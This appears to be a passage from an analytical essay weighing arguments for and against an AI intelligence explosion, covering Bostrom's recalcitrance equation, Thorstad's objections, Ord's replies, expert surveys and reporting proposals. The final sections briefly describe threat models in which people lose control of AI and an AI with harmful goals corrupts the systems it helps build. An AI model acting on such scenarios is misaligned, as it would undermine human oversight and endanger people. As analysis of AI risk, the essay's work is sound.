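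He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

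The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because a steady rise in chess ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. But Thorstad can reply that defenders of an intelligence explosion must then choose a scale and show that a machine with a much higher score on it is much better at designing AI.

### A single example and Moore's law

Chalmers's argument relies on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. In his view, a relatively small difference in design ability explains why Turing invented a computer and the average person invents nothing important.

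Thorstad replies that this is one example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that intelligence differs from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. Chalmers himself had thought the proportionality thesis might be the best place to attack his argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper focused on it.

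Ord agrees that measurements over a limited range can't establish an explosion, but adds that they can't rule one out either. High returns are some evidence for an explosion and low returns some evidence against it, but returns could change later. Someone who accepts Thorstad's burden of proof will see this uncertainty as a reason to doubt an explosion, while someone who started out thinking an explosion about as likely as not will stay undecided.

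Bostrom's argument uses the equation

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom assumes that AI supplies optimisation power in proportion to its intelligence, and that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Doubling intelligence then makes progress four times as fast, so the growth exponent is 2.

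He bases the second assumption on Moore's law, supposing that computers kept doubling in capability with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that a doubling eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it once had, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

This is correct for the effort per doubling, but Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit. After 20 doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did. If that doubling takes 18 times the effort of the first, the effort per added transistor has fallen by a factor of more than 50,000. Bostrom's equation then gives a growth exponent of about 1.8 for transistors, still well above 1. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the number of transistors.

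Bostrom also suggests that AI could improve through more data, better hardware or a single clever insight into software. Thorstad thinks some of these are plausible sources of improvement, but sees no evidence that they would keep growth fast for long enough.

### Replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

A commenter on *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the point that underlies returns to research, that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. On this view, the best case for an explosion requires only that AI do vastly more intellectual work than people can, not that intelligence have a scale. Rapid gains in intelligence might follow from that work.

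The same commenter disputed that accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim. Some economic historians find that growth has followed a hyperbola over the very long run, so the commenter thought it fairly ordinary to expect the pattern to continue. But world population stopped following a hyperbola in the 1960s. So how extraordinary an explosion seems depends partly on whether we give more weight to the past ten thousand years or to the past sixty.

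Another commenter asked why growth has to be sustained, since a few days of an intelligence explosion might be enough. The reply was that the change might otherwise be too small. If acceleration ends early, the result may resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break in history. The commenter answered that history changes fundamentally once humans are no longer the most intelligent agents, even if growth after that is only exponential.

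Much of this disagreement disappears if we count doublings instead of days. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, which could happen in a week or over several centuries. Thorstad is right that growth has to continue through all ten without levelling off. But if two doublings were enough to give an AI control over what happened to humanity, it would already have caused the break the objector had in mind.

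### Whether the obstacles would come early

Loosemore and Goertzel try to show that the usual obstacles would not stop AI before it was 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. They assume an AI that understands its own design and can work as well as the best human researchers. They go through Anders Sandberg's list of possible obstacles, including a lack of investment, slow experiments, complex software and signal delays.

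If the software proved too complex to improve, for example, they thought the AI could run the same software on faster hardware. Nerve cells exchange signals roughly once a millisecond, and electronic parts could be at least a thousand times as fast. If the first such AI needed a supercomputer, there would initially be few copies, but cheaper hardware would gradually allow more. They also expected investors and governments to fund AI heavily once it clearly worked, and this part of their forecast has held up well.

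They find slow experiments the hardest obstacle to judge. Their main argument is that research organisations already complain about a shortage of good scientists. It would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed, so they infer that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment.

But two shortages at the same time need not be a coincidence. A company that divides its budget sensibly spends on researchers and equipment until a little more money for either would help about equally. It may then be short of both, as many AI companies are short of both researchers and chips. Even if experiments could go faster, the argument doesn't show how much faster. The limit might be a threefold speed-up, far below the thousandfold one that Loosemore and Goertzel consider.

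Loosemore and Goertzel admit that the obstacles could interact in ways nobody can foresee, and they warn against conclusions that seem too firm. They would also count a rise to 1,000 times the human level over a century as an explosion of sorts. Their claim is easier to defend than Bostrom's because a century leaves time to build factories and wait for experiments.

### How likely experts consider an explosion

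Thorstad describes the supporters of the singularity hypothesis as a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers. More researchers accept a weaker claim. In a 2022 survey by Zach Stein-Perlman and colleagues, about half gave at least even odds to the basic argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. This claim is conditional and allows for a plateau soon afterwards.

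Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 60% chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one is also conditional on AI taking over the research. An overall forecast would have to include the chance that this happens.

Some of the people building AI now think an explosion may be starting. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading figures in the industry believe machines are beginning to speed up their own development. They can see results that outsiders can't, but they also benefit if investors believe them. Even if they are right that an explosion is starting, we can't tell from that how far it would go.

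Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is significant because he had been more optimistic before, but it is about losing control and isn't an estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion is.

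### Danger without an explosion

Thorstad thinks doubts about an explosion weaken one well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a single system might improve so quickly that nobody could compete with it. If AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to respond. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe then has to explain how less powerful systems would cause one, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to later generations who know more.

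Ord warns that progress could be dangerous even without an explosion. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. Capability that would have followed the curve A(t) with human researchers alone now follows A(10t), so the world gets a decade of progress every year.

A growth limit would not remove this danger. With human research, the earlier S-curve, which starts at 1 and has a limit of 100, reaches 50 after 46 years and 99 after 92 years. At ten times the speed, it reaches the same levels after 4.6 and 9.2 years. The plateau is no higher, but governments and safety researchers have a tenth of the time to prepare for it.

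Ord expects faster AI research to outpace work on safety and the ability of companies and governments to respond. Each new model might also be a larger step up from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a larger lead in capability, so one company would be more likely to dominate the field. An AI with harmful goals could also corrupt the systems it helps build.

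He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then see whether the loop was getting shorter. But a company's generation time could stay the same while each new model brought a bigger improvement than the last, so governments would need to track the size of the improvements too.
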